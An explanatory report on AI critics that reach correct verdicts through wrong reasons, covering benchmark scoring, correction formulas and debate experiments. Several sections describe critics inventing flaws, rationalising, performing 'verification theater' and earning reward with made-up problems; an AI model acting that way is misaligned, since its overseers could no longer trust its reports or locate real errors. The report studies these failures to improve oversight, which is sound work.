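# Correct verdicts reached through wrong reasons in model-written critiques

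## Critics, verdicts and reasons

A critic is a language model that assesses an answer from a person or a model. Its critique normally has two parts, a verdict and an explanation. The verdict is a label that a computer can score, either marking the answer as sound or flawed or picking the better of two answers. The explanation gives the reasons for the verdict. When the verdict is "flawed", the explanation usually includes a stated flaw, which is the specific error the critic claims to find in the answer. A critic can reject an answer that is in fact flawed but blame a step that is correct. Because many benchmarks score only the verdict, such a critique often gets full marks.

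### What written critiques are for

People want critics partly because capable models are hard to supervise. People train a model by judging its answers, and they judge badly when the answers are too long or too technical for them to check. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) proposed written critiques as a remedy, assuming that a reported flaw is easier to confirm than to find. They trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they had the model's critiques. The critiques also helped them find the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries written to mislead.

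This use depends on the explanation. A verdict of "flawed" with no explanation leaves the reader to check the whole answer, and a false explanation is arguably worse because it sends the reader to the wrong place. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this point about software security, where a developer who trusts a report that gives the wrong cause is likely to change harmless code and leave the real bug unfixed.

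Developers also use critiques to train other models. A generative reward model assesses one or more answers in writing, then gives a preference or score that serves as the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), tests a related arrangement. A strong model wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge model decided whether the solution was correct. The judge was more accurate with a critic than without one in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. This checking matters because, as Elasky and colleagues note, critics can invent problems.

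In 2022, Saunders and his co-workers treated the parts of a critique as separate tasks: detecting whether a summary had any flaw, writing the criticism, and judging whether a given criticism was valid and helpful. They found no clear trend of the writing catching up with detecting flaws as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. This gave reason to doubt that a good score on verdicts would guarantee good explanations.

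### Three critiques of one solution

Take an invented problem. A school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils, gives 20 pencils to the office and shares the rest equally among 4 classes. Each class uses 5 pencils. How many do the classes have left between them? A model answers in five steps:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 pencils bought.
2. 96 − 20 = 76 pencils for the classes.
3. 76 ÷ 4 = 18 pencils for each class.
4. 18 − 5 = 13 pencils left in each class.
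5. 13 × 4 = 52 pencils left in all.

Step 3 of the solution is wrong because 76 ÷ 4 is 19, and the final answer should be 56. Three critics read the solution, and all return the verdict "flawed". Critic A writes that 76 ÷ 4 is 19. Critic B writes that step 2 is wrong because 96 − 20 is 86. Critic C writes that the solution is terse and hard to follow.

Only A has found the error. A pupil who took B's advice would replace a correct number with a wrong one and keep the faulty division. C's remark may be true, but it has no bearing on why the answer is wrong. A verdict-only score, which compares the verdict with a label and ignores the explanation, gives A, B and C full marks. A reason-checked score gives credit only when the verdict and the explanation are both correct, so it credits A alone. It takes more work to compute because a grader must decide whether each explanation is correct. The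 grader usually needs a reference flaw to compare the explanation with, which is the error that the benchmark's makers recorded for that answer (here, the division in step 3).

Real critiques fall into similar groups. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested models as reviewers of circuit-design code and had graders sort the explanations behind correct "buggy" verdicts. An explanation was "grounded" if it named the real defect, "spurious" if it asserted a defect that did not exist, and "vague" if it pointed to nothing concrete. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) studied models that choose between two answers, and its grading instructions are worded more strictly. An explanation fails if it says only that one answer is more accurate, or if it names an error other than the main one planted in the worse answer.

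### Four combinations

For a flawed answer, verdict and reason can combine in four ways.

| | Right reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict ("flawed")** | The critic rejects the solution and corrects the division in step 3. | The critic rejects the solution and blames the subtraction in step 2. |
| **Wrong verdict ("sound")** | The critic notes that 76 ÷ 4 is 19, yet accepts the solution. | The critic accepts the solution and reports that every step is correct. |

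This report is about critics that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, especially those that reject a flawed answer for a flaw the answer does not have. *DREA* (2026), a paper on finding security vulnerabilities, calls this a "lucky hit". A wrong reason can be false, irrelevant like C's complaint, or so general that it misses the flaw that matters.

A critique can pair a wrong verdict with a right reason. Mahmud found 15 responses in which a model gave a verdict and then gave reasoning that supported the opposite one. In one of them, Google's Gemma 4 labelled a circuit correct, then explained that the circuit computed XOR where the specification required XNOR, its inverse.

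A critique can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason when the solution is correct. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes critiques that accept a correct solution but still claim an error in one of its steps. This matters less than it does for a wrong solution, since nobody needs to repair the answer.

The table doesn't account for critiques that make several claims, only some of which are wrong. For example, a critic might correct step 3 and then add B's false charge against step 2. The rating guide for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) scores correctness as a proportion, separately from the strength of the critique. Under that guide, adding a serious false claim to a good critique typically lowers its correctness score but not its strength score. A benchmark with only two grades for explanations has to give the mixed critique one or the other.

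A wrong reason also differs from an unfaithful one, which is a correct explanation that did not cause the verdict. For example, a critic might reject the pencil solution because of its length and notice the division only while writing its explanation. Comparing a stated flaw with a reference flaw cannot detect unfaithfulness, which is a separate problem not covered here.

### The two CriticBenches

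Early benchmarks for critics, two of which share the name CriticBench, typically scored only the verdict. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earlier CriticBench and defined critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries", which seems to require explaining the flaws. The data came from three existing test sets: grade-school mathematics, short programming tasks, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Google's PaLM-2 models wrote about 780,000 responses, which the researchers filtered down to about 3,000, preferring wrong answers that looked convincing. No human labeling was needed, because a program compared the final number with the known answer, ran the code against its tests, or checked which multiple-choice option the model had picked.

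A critic taking this test first wrote an analysis of the response and then a judgment, "correct" or "incorrect". The score was the accuracy of the judgment. Luo and colleagues state that they disregarded whether the analysis was right, because earlier work had found that when a model's intermediate reasoning is accurate, its final answer tends to be accurate too, so the judgment could stand in for the analysis. This argument is weaker for critics than for the models in the earlier work, which solved problems and typically had to find one answer among a great many. A critic chooses between only two verdicts, so it can much more easily reach the right one without a sound analysis.

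The second CriticBench came from Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*. It is broader, with about 3,800 responses drawn from 15 datasets in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, code and algorithmic tasks. It also uses a different metric, the F1 score, with "wrong" as the class to detect. Let *m* be the number of responses that the critic classifies as wrong and *n* the number that really are wrong, and let *q* equal 1 for each response that the critic correctly classifies as wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

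$$S_p = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i}{m}, \qquad S_r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i}{n}, \qquad S_f = \frac{2\,S_p\,S_r}{S_p + S_r}.$$

Here *S_p* is precision, the share of the critic's rejections that are of wrong responses. *S_r* is recall, the share of wrong responses that the critic rejects, and *S_f* is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a critic reads 100 responses, 50 of them wrong, and rejects 60, of which 45 are wrong. Precision is 45/60, or 0.75, recall is 45/50, or 0.90, and F1 is 0.82. F1 doesn't depend on the critic's explanations, so it would still be 0.82 if all 45 correct rejections were based on invented errors.

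A critic could take this test without giving any analysis. Lin and colleagues ran some models under two prompts, one asking for an analysis and one asking only for the answer, and scored both the same way. GPT-4 did slightly better without the analysis (81.6 against 78.8, on a scale of 100). The researchers used GPT-4 to flag responses under review that reached the correct answer by incorrect reasoning, and settled disagreements by hand, but they did not check the critiques in this way.

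They had practical reasons for this. In discussing limitations, they point out that detailed scoring criteria don't carry over from one task to another, that reliable human grading is expensive, and that GPT-4, the obvious automatic grader at the time, made errors and had biases. They add that using GPT-4 as the grader would have ruled out using the benchmark to test GPT-4 itself. Scoring against a label avoids these problems because it is cheap and objective, works the same way for code and arithmetic, and doesn't require anyone to read the critique. This was a reasonable trade-off in 2023 and 2024, although a human audit by Tang and colleagues later found that about a quarter of one model's critiques on the 2024 benchmark combined a matching verdict with a poor analysis.

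(A third benchmark, *CriticEval* (2024), also first appeared under the name CriticBench. It asks critics for a score instead of a verdict.)

Some newer benchmarks report scores both for verdicts alone and for verdicts with correct reasons, and better models still show a gap between the two. *SBVUL* (2026) tests models on pairs of functions, one with a security vulnerability and one with it patched. Scored on labels alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 84 pairs right at its higher effort setting, and DeepSeek V4.1 got 59. When the models also had to identify the actual vulnerability, the counts fell to 73 and 42.

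### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two rates describe a critic's verdicts, regardless of the reasons it gives. The detection rate is the share of flawed answers that the critic rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it rejects. The critic in the example above rejected 45 of 50 flawed answers and 15 of 50 sound ones, so its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 30%.

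These names need fixing because papers disagree about which class is "positive". Lin and colleagues and Mahmud treat the flaw as the thing to detect, as a doctor treats a disease. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, count a valid proof as positive, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) does the same with a correct solution. In the debate experiments, likewise, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the judge endorsed. The same two rates therefore appear under a variety of names:

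| Source | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | recall | no separate figure |
| Mahmud | 1 − false acceptance rate | false rejection rate |
| Kong and colleagues | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| *When Does Verification Pay Off?* | 1 − false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Elasky and colleagues | 1 − false positive rate | false negative rate |

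Mahmud's abbreviation FAR stands for false acceptance rate, the share of buggy modules that a reviewer passes, not false alarm rate.

Papers also define F1 differently, so their scores are comparable only where the formulas match. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) defines it as the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on incorrect items, which Kong and colleagues call "Balanced F1". The critic in the example is right on 70% of sound answers and 90% of flawed ones, so it scores 0.79 by this formula and 0.82 by the formula of the 2024 CriticBench. The ordinary F1, with sound answers as the positive class, would be 0.78.

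## How a wrong reason earns a correct verdict

### Splitting the detection rate

Some of a critic's correct rejections come from finding the flaw, and others come from a complaint that has nothing to do with it. The detection rate counts both. To separate them, suppose that a critic finds the true flaw in a flawed answer with probability *d*, and always rejects the answer when it does. When it misses the flaw, it may still reject the answer for a spurious reason, with probability *g*. Its detection rate *R* is then

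$$R = d + (1-d)\,g.$$

A sound answer has no flaw to find, so every rejection of a sound answer is spurious. If the critic rejects sound answers at the same rate *g*, its false alarm rate *F* equals *g*. Putting *F* in place of *g* and solving for *d* gives

$$R - F = d\,(1-F), \qquad d = \frac{R-F}{1-F}.$$

Anyone with the verdicts and labels can compute *R* and *F* without reading the explanations and, under this assumption, use them to estimate how often the critic finds the real flaw. The formula corrects for luck, and Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) use one of the same form in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They asked eight critics to name the first false step in physics solutions, then corrected the scores for the hits expected from picking steps at random.

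Take 100 flawed and 100 sound answers, with *d* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.4:

| | 100 flawed answers | 100 sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected for the true flaw | 50 | – |
| Rejected for a spurious reason | 20 | 40 |
| Accepted | 30 | 60 |

The detection rate *R* is 70% and the false alarm rate *F* is 40%. Of the 70 correct rejections, 20 (29%) have a wrong reason, but a verdict-only score gives all 70 full marks. The formula gives the true share of flaws the critic found, (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Subtracting *F* from *R* without dividing would give 0.3, which is too low, because only the 50 flawed answers whose flaw the critic missed can be rejected for a wrong reason.

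### Where the correction fails

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the critic spuriously rejects flawed and sound answers equally often. If *d* stays at 0.5 but the critic rejects 40% of the flawed answers whose flaw it missed and only 10% of the sound ones, the detection rate is still 70%, while the false alarm rate drops to 10%. The formula then gives (0.7 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.67, although the critic still finds the true flaw in only half of the flawed answers. This implies that about 3 of the 70 correct rejections have a wrong reason, but the actual number is still 20.

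Write *g*<sub>f</sub> for the rate of spurious rejection among missed flawed answers and *g*<sub>s</sub> for the rate among sound ones. The formula then misses the true *d* by

$$\frac{(1-d)\,(g_f-g_s)}{1-g_s}.$$

The estimate of *d* is too high when spurious rejections are more common on flawed answers, and too low when they are more common on sound ones. The second case can happen if the flawed answers are unusually convincing, as in benchmarks whose makers select for that. Swapping the two rates in the example gives a detection rate of 55% and an estimate of 0.25.

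Verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which case applies. A detection rate of 70% is compatible with *d* = 0.7 and no spurious rejections of flawed answers, with *d* = 0 and spurious rejections of 70% of them, or with anything in between. The detection rate only sets an upper limit on *d*. The eight critics in the physics study had an average detection rate of 62% and an average false alarm rate of 34%. From these averages, the formula gives a *d* of about 0.42, but on average the critics named the exact first false step in only 26% of flawed solutions. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement over which step was the first false one.

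### Why spurious rejections cluster on flawed answers

Spurious rejections fall more often on flawed answers when the critic reacts to something that tends to accompany flaws. This might be a surface cue, such as length or tone, or something outside the answer, such as how hard the question looks. Models get hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, so a critic that is more likely to reject answers to hard-looking questions will reject flawed answers more often than sound ones without checking any of them.

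*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* directly tests one surface cue, length. It pads the worse of two answers to about twice its original length, leaves the planted error in place, and counts a judge as robust only if the judge chooses the better answer both with and without the padding. On a hard subset of the items, the best and worst of seven judges were 74 percentage points apart on this measure. A judge that changes its verdict when the padding is added was not relying on the error alone.

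A critic may also distrust whatever looks unfamiliar. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, reports that its three best judges sometimes rejected correct competition-mathematics solutions that used uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation. These were false alarms, so *F* partly captures this habit. But solutions with ordinary mistakes seem likely to look odd more often than correct ones do. If so, the habit will cause more rejections of flawed answers than *F* accounts for.

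#### Comparing final answers

A critic can also reach a verdict by solving the problem and comparing answers. Suppose it reads the pencil solution from the previous section, which ends in 52 when the right answer is 56. The critic miscalculates 76 ÷ 4 as 17, arrives at 48 pencils, and correctly rejects the solution, but for the false reason that the answer should be 48.

This habit can produce high scores. Suppose the critic solves 80% of problems correctly, and one in ten of its wrong answers matches the wrong answer in a flawed solution. It rejects a sound solution only when its own answer is wrong, so *F* is 20%. It accepts a flawed solution only when it makes the matching mistake, which happens 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so *R* is 98%. The correction formula then gives *d* = 0.975, even though the critic has not looked at any of the working.

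Older models judged answers much as if they only compared them with their own. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave models an answer to each of 300 grade-school mathematics problems and asked whether it was true or false. People then checked the models' reasoning by hand. The false answers were random numbers with the right number of digits, so they rarely matched a model's own mistakes. A real solver's errors would match more often. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 78–79% of the problems. If it had only compared answers, it would have called almost all the false answers false, along with 21–22% of the true ones. It called 97% of the false answers false, along with 24% of the true ones.

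A critic and a solver should make the same mistakes most often when they are alike. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong solutions from itself or from a model in its own family. Comparing answers would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for familiar reasoning, which is the paper's explanation.

A disagreement between two answers does not show where the solution went wrong, so a critic that has to explain its verdict may invent the location. Yeadon and colleagues showed this by changing only the answer they gave to the critics. They took 50 physics solutions with no known error and told seven critics that a wrong answer, taken from another model's attempt at the same question, was certainly correct. The rejection rate was 58 percentage points higher than when the critics were given the true answer.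 In 165 of the 199 new rejections (83%), the critic blamed a step in the working instead of the conclusion. If the solutions were labelled correctly, those steps contained no errors.

The effect also ran the other way. When the researchers certified the wrong answers of 82 flawed solutions as correct, rejections fell by 66 points compared with giving the true answer, and by 39 points compared with giving no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a critic had identified the exact false step when given no answer, it accepted the solution once the wrong answer was certified. The conflicting answers in these experiments were supplied to the critic and certified as correct, and a critic might give less weight to an answer it worked out itself. Still, the experiments show that a critic can turn a disagreement about the conclusion into a specific, false claim about the reasoning.

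#### Repeating what others said

A critic that sees someone else's opinion can adopt it, as the judges could in the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was the critic and its gpt-oss-20B was the judge, the critic disagreed with about 47% of the wrong programs and 4% of the right ones. A judge that copied the critic without reading any code would have had the same rates, and under the formula it would have counted as finding the flaw 44% of the time. Anyone who defers to a critic that does better than chance will likewise object to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

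### How the judges in the debate study reasoned

Elasky and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus answer a questionnaire about the transcripts to find out what the judges and critics had done before giving a verdict. They then sorted the reasoning into four modes. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule that transforms coloured grids.

| Mode | What the judge or critic does | Where it was common |
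|---|---|---|
| Verification | Traces the code, derives the rule again or builds a counterexample | Correct verdicts by the stronger judges |
| Shortcut | Restates a claim, or defers to a consensus, without checking | Wrong acceptances of code by gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B (92–100%) |
| Frame inheritance | Adopts the solver's rule or breakdown of the task and checks only against that | Wrong acceptances of grid puzzles (89–100%) |
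| Rationalisation | Builds a plausible argument for a wrong verdict | Wrong rejections (67–100%) |

The judges sometimes reached correct verdicts without checking anything. Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, rejected many wrong programs without doing the work to justify it, and the reviewer called between 30% and 75% of its correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format. gpt-oss-20B verified in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the solver's side, but in 16–31% when it also saw a critic. Its accuracy hardly changed, so someone looking only at the verdicts would not have noticed that it was checking less often.

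These percentages are rough because a single model did the labelling, the researchers did not check its labels against human ones, and for code it read only about 20 transcripts for each kind of right or wrong verdict. The drop in gpt-oss-20B's verification is more reliable evidence than any single percentage, because a constant bias in the labelling would not have hidden it.

A lucky rejection in this sense can still rest on a correct reason. A judge that repeats a critic's correct counterexample without running it has checked nothing, but the flaw it states is real, so it would get credit under a reason-checked score. The taxonomy also defines rationalisation as arguing for a wrong verdict, which excludes invented reasons for correct verdicts. In one transcript, a judge rejected a correct program by claiming that a write to position −1 of a list would corrupt the last element, although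 the line just above the write rules that case out. If the program had contained an unrelated bug, the same invented reason would have counted as a successful detection.

Inventions like this were more common for code than for grids. Critics wrongly objected to a correct solution in 3–11% of the programming debates and in less than 2% of the grid puzzles. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to plausibility, since a false trace through a program can convince a reader who isn't running it, whereas anyone can check a false rule against several worked examples.

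### Guessing and the number of possible answers

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation, which was already raised about the first CriticBench. A critic can easily guess the right verdict when there are only two, whereas a solver can rarely guess the right number.

Suppose a model reasons soundly half the time and otherwise picks at random from *k* options. With *k* = 2, it is right 75% of the time, and a third of its right answers are guesses. With *k* = 1,000, it is right just over 50% of the time, and only about one in a thousand of its right answers is a guess. Wang and colleagues note that builders of mathematics training sets already drop true-or-false and multiple-choice questions for this reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. That remedy isn't available for a critic whose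 job is to choose between two responses.

Their own comparison fits the argument. Right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while in preference judging the rate of right choices with flawed critiques was 26% to 44% in the models they cite. Other studies suggest that a large answer space gives good but incomplete protection. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gave very low marks for reasoning to 66 of 996 solutions with correct final answers (6.6%). Yeadon and colleagues found a reasoning error in 24 of 154 physics solutions with correct answers, but only two of these lacked a valid argument for the answer. One of the two had to count the energy levels below a threshold. It wrongly took two distinct levels to be identical, but the count was still right because both lay below the threshold.

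The argument explains guessing but not critics that follow cues. A guess has no connection with whether the answer is flawed, so a guesser rejects sound answers as readily as the flawed ones it has failed to understand. In that case *F* equals *g*, the correction formula works, and the two rates are enough to measure guessing. But a critic that compares final answers has information about whether the answer is wrong, and neither its high detection rate nor its fairly low false alarm rate reveals that it lacks information about why.

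The number of options also matters less than how many faulty lines of reasoning lead to the right one. Song and colleagues gave models five-option questions in which the correct choice was always "Something else". On a set of deductive puzzles, GPT-4o picked it 84% of the time but reasoned correctly only 42% of the time. Even if all its correct reasoning led to the right choice, it must have chosen correctly in about 72% of the cases where its reasoning was faulty, compared with 20% for blind guessing. This is probably because a model picks "Something else" when it works out a wrong answer and doesn't see it on the list, though weaker models rarely chose it at all. "Flawed" is a similar catch-all, because almost any disagreement with an answer, justified or not, leads to that verdict.

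Giving the critic more than two verdicts to choose from makes it harder to guess the right one, but doesn't force it to find the flaw. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to give mathematical proofs one of three scores. They point out that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score while inventing the problems.

### Correct acceptances

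A critic can also accept a sound answer for bad reasons. This is much harder to catch than a wrong reason for a rejection, because a correct acceptance usually states no flaw, and a sound answer has no reference flaw to compare it with. For many reason-checked scores, graders therefore check the reasons only on flawed answers and count any acceptance of a sound answer as correct. In the example with 100 sound answers, the critic accepts 60, and nobody knows how many of those it checked.

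Shao and colleagues' method for automatically labelling new proofs shows the asymmetry. Their system generated many analyses of each proof and used further model calls to check whether any reported problems were real. If no problem was confirmed, the system labelled the proof correct without checking the reasoning of the analyses that had approved it. Many analyses are unlikely to all miss the same error if they fail independently, but the method gives little protection against a blind spot they share.

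An acceptance can look thorough and still contain no real check. In one case from the debate study, a judge working without a critic approved a program that builds trees, based on a table of ticks. It had retraced only the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, and it had declared one operation safe because of an irrelevant check. Claude Opus called this "verification theater". The program was wrong, so the label showed that the judge had erred, but the same table would have earned full marks on a correct program. To catch this, a grader would have to assess what the critic examined as well as what it concluded. Having the judge choose between two answers avoids part of the problem, since one answer is always worse and the judge can name its fault.

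### Labels for answers and labels for reasoning

A label can also describe something other than what the critic is judging. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) distinguishes outcome evaluation, which judges whether the final answer is correct, from process evaluation, which judges each step. A problem arises when a critic judges the steps but the benchmark scores its verdict against the correctness of the final answer.

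Suppose the pencil solution contained another slip, with step 4 reading 18 − 5 = 14. The final step would then give the correct answer, 14 × 4 = 56. A critic that rejects the solution because 76 ÷ 4 is 19 has found a real error. But a benchmark that labels solutions by their final answers would mark that rejection as a false alarm, and would give credit to a critic that accepts the solution without checking anything.

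The physics data show how much this can matter. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer with an error somewhere in the working. Imagine two critics, one that detects every reasoning error and another that only compares the final answer with a trusted key:

| Critic | Scored by final answer | Scored by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detects every reasoning error | Detection 100%, false alarms 16% | Detection 100%, false alarms 0% |
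| Compares final answers only | Detection 100%, false alarms 0% | Detection 78%, false alarms 0% |

With answer-level labels, a critic that reads none of the working scores higher than one that reads it perfectly. Even with reasoning-level labels, the critic that skips the working reaches a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions) of 0.89, while the eight real critics averaged 0.64 without access to the answer. Because its false alarm rate is zero, the correction formula counts all of its rejections as well founded, even though this critic cannot locate any errors.

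Reasoning-level labels have problems of their own. In the physics study, physicists and a panel of two models agreed on 96% of the solutions they had both labelled when judging whether the final answer was correct, but on only 79% when judging whether the working contained an error. Most of the 24 errors in solutions with correct answers were minor: the solver had fixed them or abandoned that line of thought, they concerned a side remark, or the answer didn't depend on them. Whether a critic deserves credit for rejecting such a solution depends on what the user wants to know. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics with final-answer grading out of their main experiments for this reason. In a pilot debate on an inequality problem, the critic had approved a correct final number while accepting the main step of the proof without checking it, and the final-answer label couldn't record this.

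## Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

One way to test whether a stated flaw is real is to fix it and see whether the answer comes out right. *RealCritic*, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, scores critiques this way. The critic follows its critique with a corrected solution and gets credit only if that solution reaches the right answer. The researchers justify this method with an audit in which people reread critiques that another benchmark would have scored by verdict.

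### The audit

The audit used 100 competition mathematics problems from the 2024 CriticBench benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, wrote an analysis and a verdict for the solutions. Graduate students in technical subjects then rated each critique as high or low quality after comparing it with a correct solution.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good critique** | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
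| **Poor critique** | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| **Total** | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

A verdict-only score gives this critic 81.3%, but only 55.3% of its critiques had both a right verdict and a good rating. Three more figures do not appear in the paper but follow from its table by calculation:

- Of the critiques with a right verdict, 32% were poor (26.0/81.3).
- Of the poor critiques, 86% had a right verdict and so passed (26.0/30.1).
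- Critiques with a wrong verdict were rated good more often (14.6/18.7, or 78%) than critiques with a right one (55.3/81.3, or 68%).

Tang and colleagues write that CriticBench wrongly passes about 30% of low-quality critiques, but the rate in their table is 86%. They may have meant the 32%, or the 30.1% of all critiques that were low-quality.

The rating instructions explain the third figure, which otherwise looks perverse. For each critique, the raters saw one description of a failure, chosen according to the solution and the verdict, and said whether it applied, rather than judging quality freely.

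| Solution | Verdict | The critique is poor if its analysis ... |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "Flawed" | misses the true error |
| Sound | "Sound" | claims an error in one of the steps |
| Flawed | "Sound" | points out an error, contradicting the verdict |
| Sound | "Flawed" | confirms every step, contradicting the verdict |

When the verdict is wrong, "good" therefore means only that the analysis agrees with it. A critique counts as good if it approves every step of a flawed solution or rejects a sound one over an invented error, and as poor if it finds the real error but still accepts the solution. So the 14.6% are critiques whose mistaken analysis matches their wrong verdict, not useful critiques that CriticBench unfairly marked wrong, and comparing 78% with 68% means little.

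The 26.0% is more informative, though it combines rejections where the critic missed the true error with acceptances where it objected to a correct step, and the paper does not separate the two. An acceptance also passes if the critic claims no error, even if it checked nothing, so the share of poor critiques among correct rejections could well be higher than 32%.

The sample is small and its exact size is unclear. The smallest number that fits the percentages in all four cells is 123 critiques (68, 18, 32 and 5). If that is the right number, the 32% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points. The paper doesn't report how many raters took part or how often they agreed. The audit is good evidence that wrong reasons were common in this model's critiques, but weak evidence for any exact rate.

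### Critique, then correct

The *RealCritic* prompt asks for three things in order:

1. The critic checks each step of the solution, stops at the first error, and explains its cause and how to fix it.
2. It gives a verdict and the number of the first wrong step.
3. It copies the steps before the error, replaces the wrong step, and continues to a new final answer. If it found no error, it repeats the original answer.

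Only the final answer counts towards the score:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{I}(y)\big], \qquad (c,\, y) \sim P(x, s, p).$$

Here *x* is a question from the benchmark, *s* is the solution under review and *p* is the prompt. The critic uses these to produce a critique *c* and a correction *y*, drawn from its output distribution *P*. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the correction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the score is its average. The critique does not appear inside the brackets, so it can affect the score only through the correction, and the formula does not ensure that it does.

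The method works as intended on the pencil problem. Critic A replaces 18 with 19 in step 3 and gets 56, the right answer. Critic B changes step 2 to 86 and ends with 66. Critic C, which criticized the terse style, has no step to change. Only A gets credit, and nobody has to read the explanations. A critic is also less likely to earn credit by luck than when it only has to choose between two verdicts.

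In one of the paper's examples, three people mow lawns for two hours. Two of them take 48 minutes per lawn and the third takes 24. The solution calculates 2.5 lawns for each of the slower two, rounds both down to 2, and gets a total of 9. According to the critique, part-finished lawns count because the three are working together. It adds their rates to get one lawn every 12 minutes, which gives the correct total of 10.

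Tang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science questions, about half of them correct. They also had each model answer the questions directly and then critique its own answers.

| Model | Answers directly | Corrects its own answers | Corrects others' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
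| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Five of the six models made their own answers worse on average. The exception was o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. The baseline for the last column is about 50%, because a critic that accepts every solution unread gets half of them right. When the researchers gave three of the models only wrong solutions, so that accepting every one would score zero, the models corrected between 37.5% and 41.5% of them.

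### Right answers that owe nothing to the critique

A critic can also ignore the solution and solve the problem from scratch. This would have raised the scores of four of the six models in the table, which did better when answering directly than when correcting other models' solutions.

Tang and colleagues anticipated this shortcut and designed a check for it in addition to the prompt. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, checks the output for critiques that solve the problem before critiquing, or that identify errors but then bypass them with a new solution. Experts reviewed 100 critiques by hand and found that 98% followed the required format, so the researchers left the check out of the standard procedure.

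This is only partly reassuring, because the check covers the order and consistency of the text, and a critic can pass it with a false diagnosis. The check also cannot detect a solution worked out before the visible text begins, which is how reasoning models such as o1-mini operate. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes recovered from mistakes planted in their reasoning and gave the right final answer without ever mentioning an error. If a model can correct a mistake without mentioning it, the critique it writes may play no part in the correction.

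A wrong diagnosis can earn credit in the same way. Critic B might blame the subtraction in step 2, redo all the arithmetic while writing its correction, and finish with 56. Something similar may have happened in one of the paper's examples, an Olympiad problem about deleting factors from an equation. The critic blamed step 2 and corrected the answer to 2. When asked whether it was sure, it blamed step 2 again but changed the answer to 2016, which is right. Neither printed correction gives an argument for its answer. The problem comes from the 2016 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the model may have remembered the answer.

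Three of the eight datasets are multiple choice, so a critic can still find the correct answer by guessing. On a four-option question, a critic that rejects a wrong answer and picks another option at random is right a third of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three models given only wrong solutions corrected 16% to 22% of them, fewer than they would have by rejecting every solution and guessing another option.

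### Sound critiques and failed repairs

The score can also be too harsh on a critic that finds the flaw but can't fix it. *CriticEval* avoids this by testing feedback and correction separately. For feedback, GPT-4 grades the written critique from 1 to 10 against a reference critique that people have reviewed. For correction, the model revises a flawed response using the reference critique, so its own weakness as a critic doesn't affect the result. Lin and colleagues also measured corrections in a separate stage, but did not use them to score the critiques.

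*CriticEval* shows that a correction depends on both the critique and the model revising the response. On mathematics and code, models fixed 43.7% of responses on average with the reference critiques, 14.4% with no critique, and 13.0% with critiques they had written themselves. Better critiques led to more corrections, but more than half the attempts failed even with the reference critiques. The 43.7% may also be inflated, because GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques for these tasks with access to the correct answers, and some of the critiques may reveal them.

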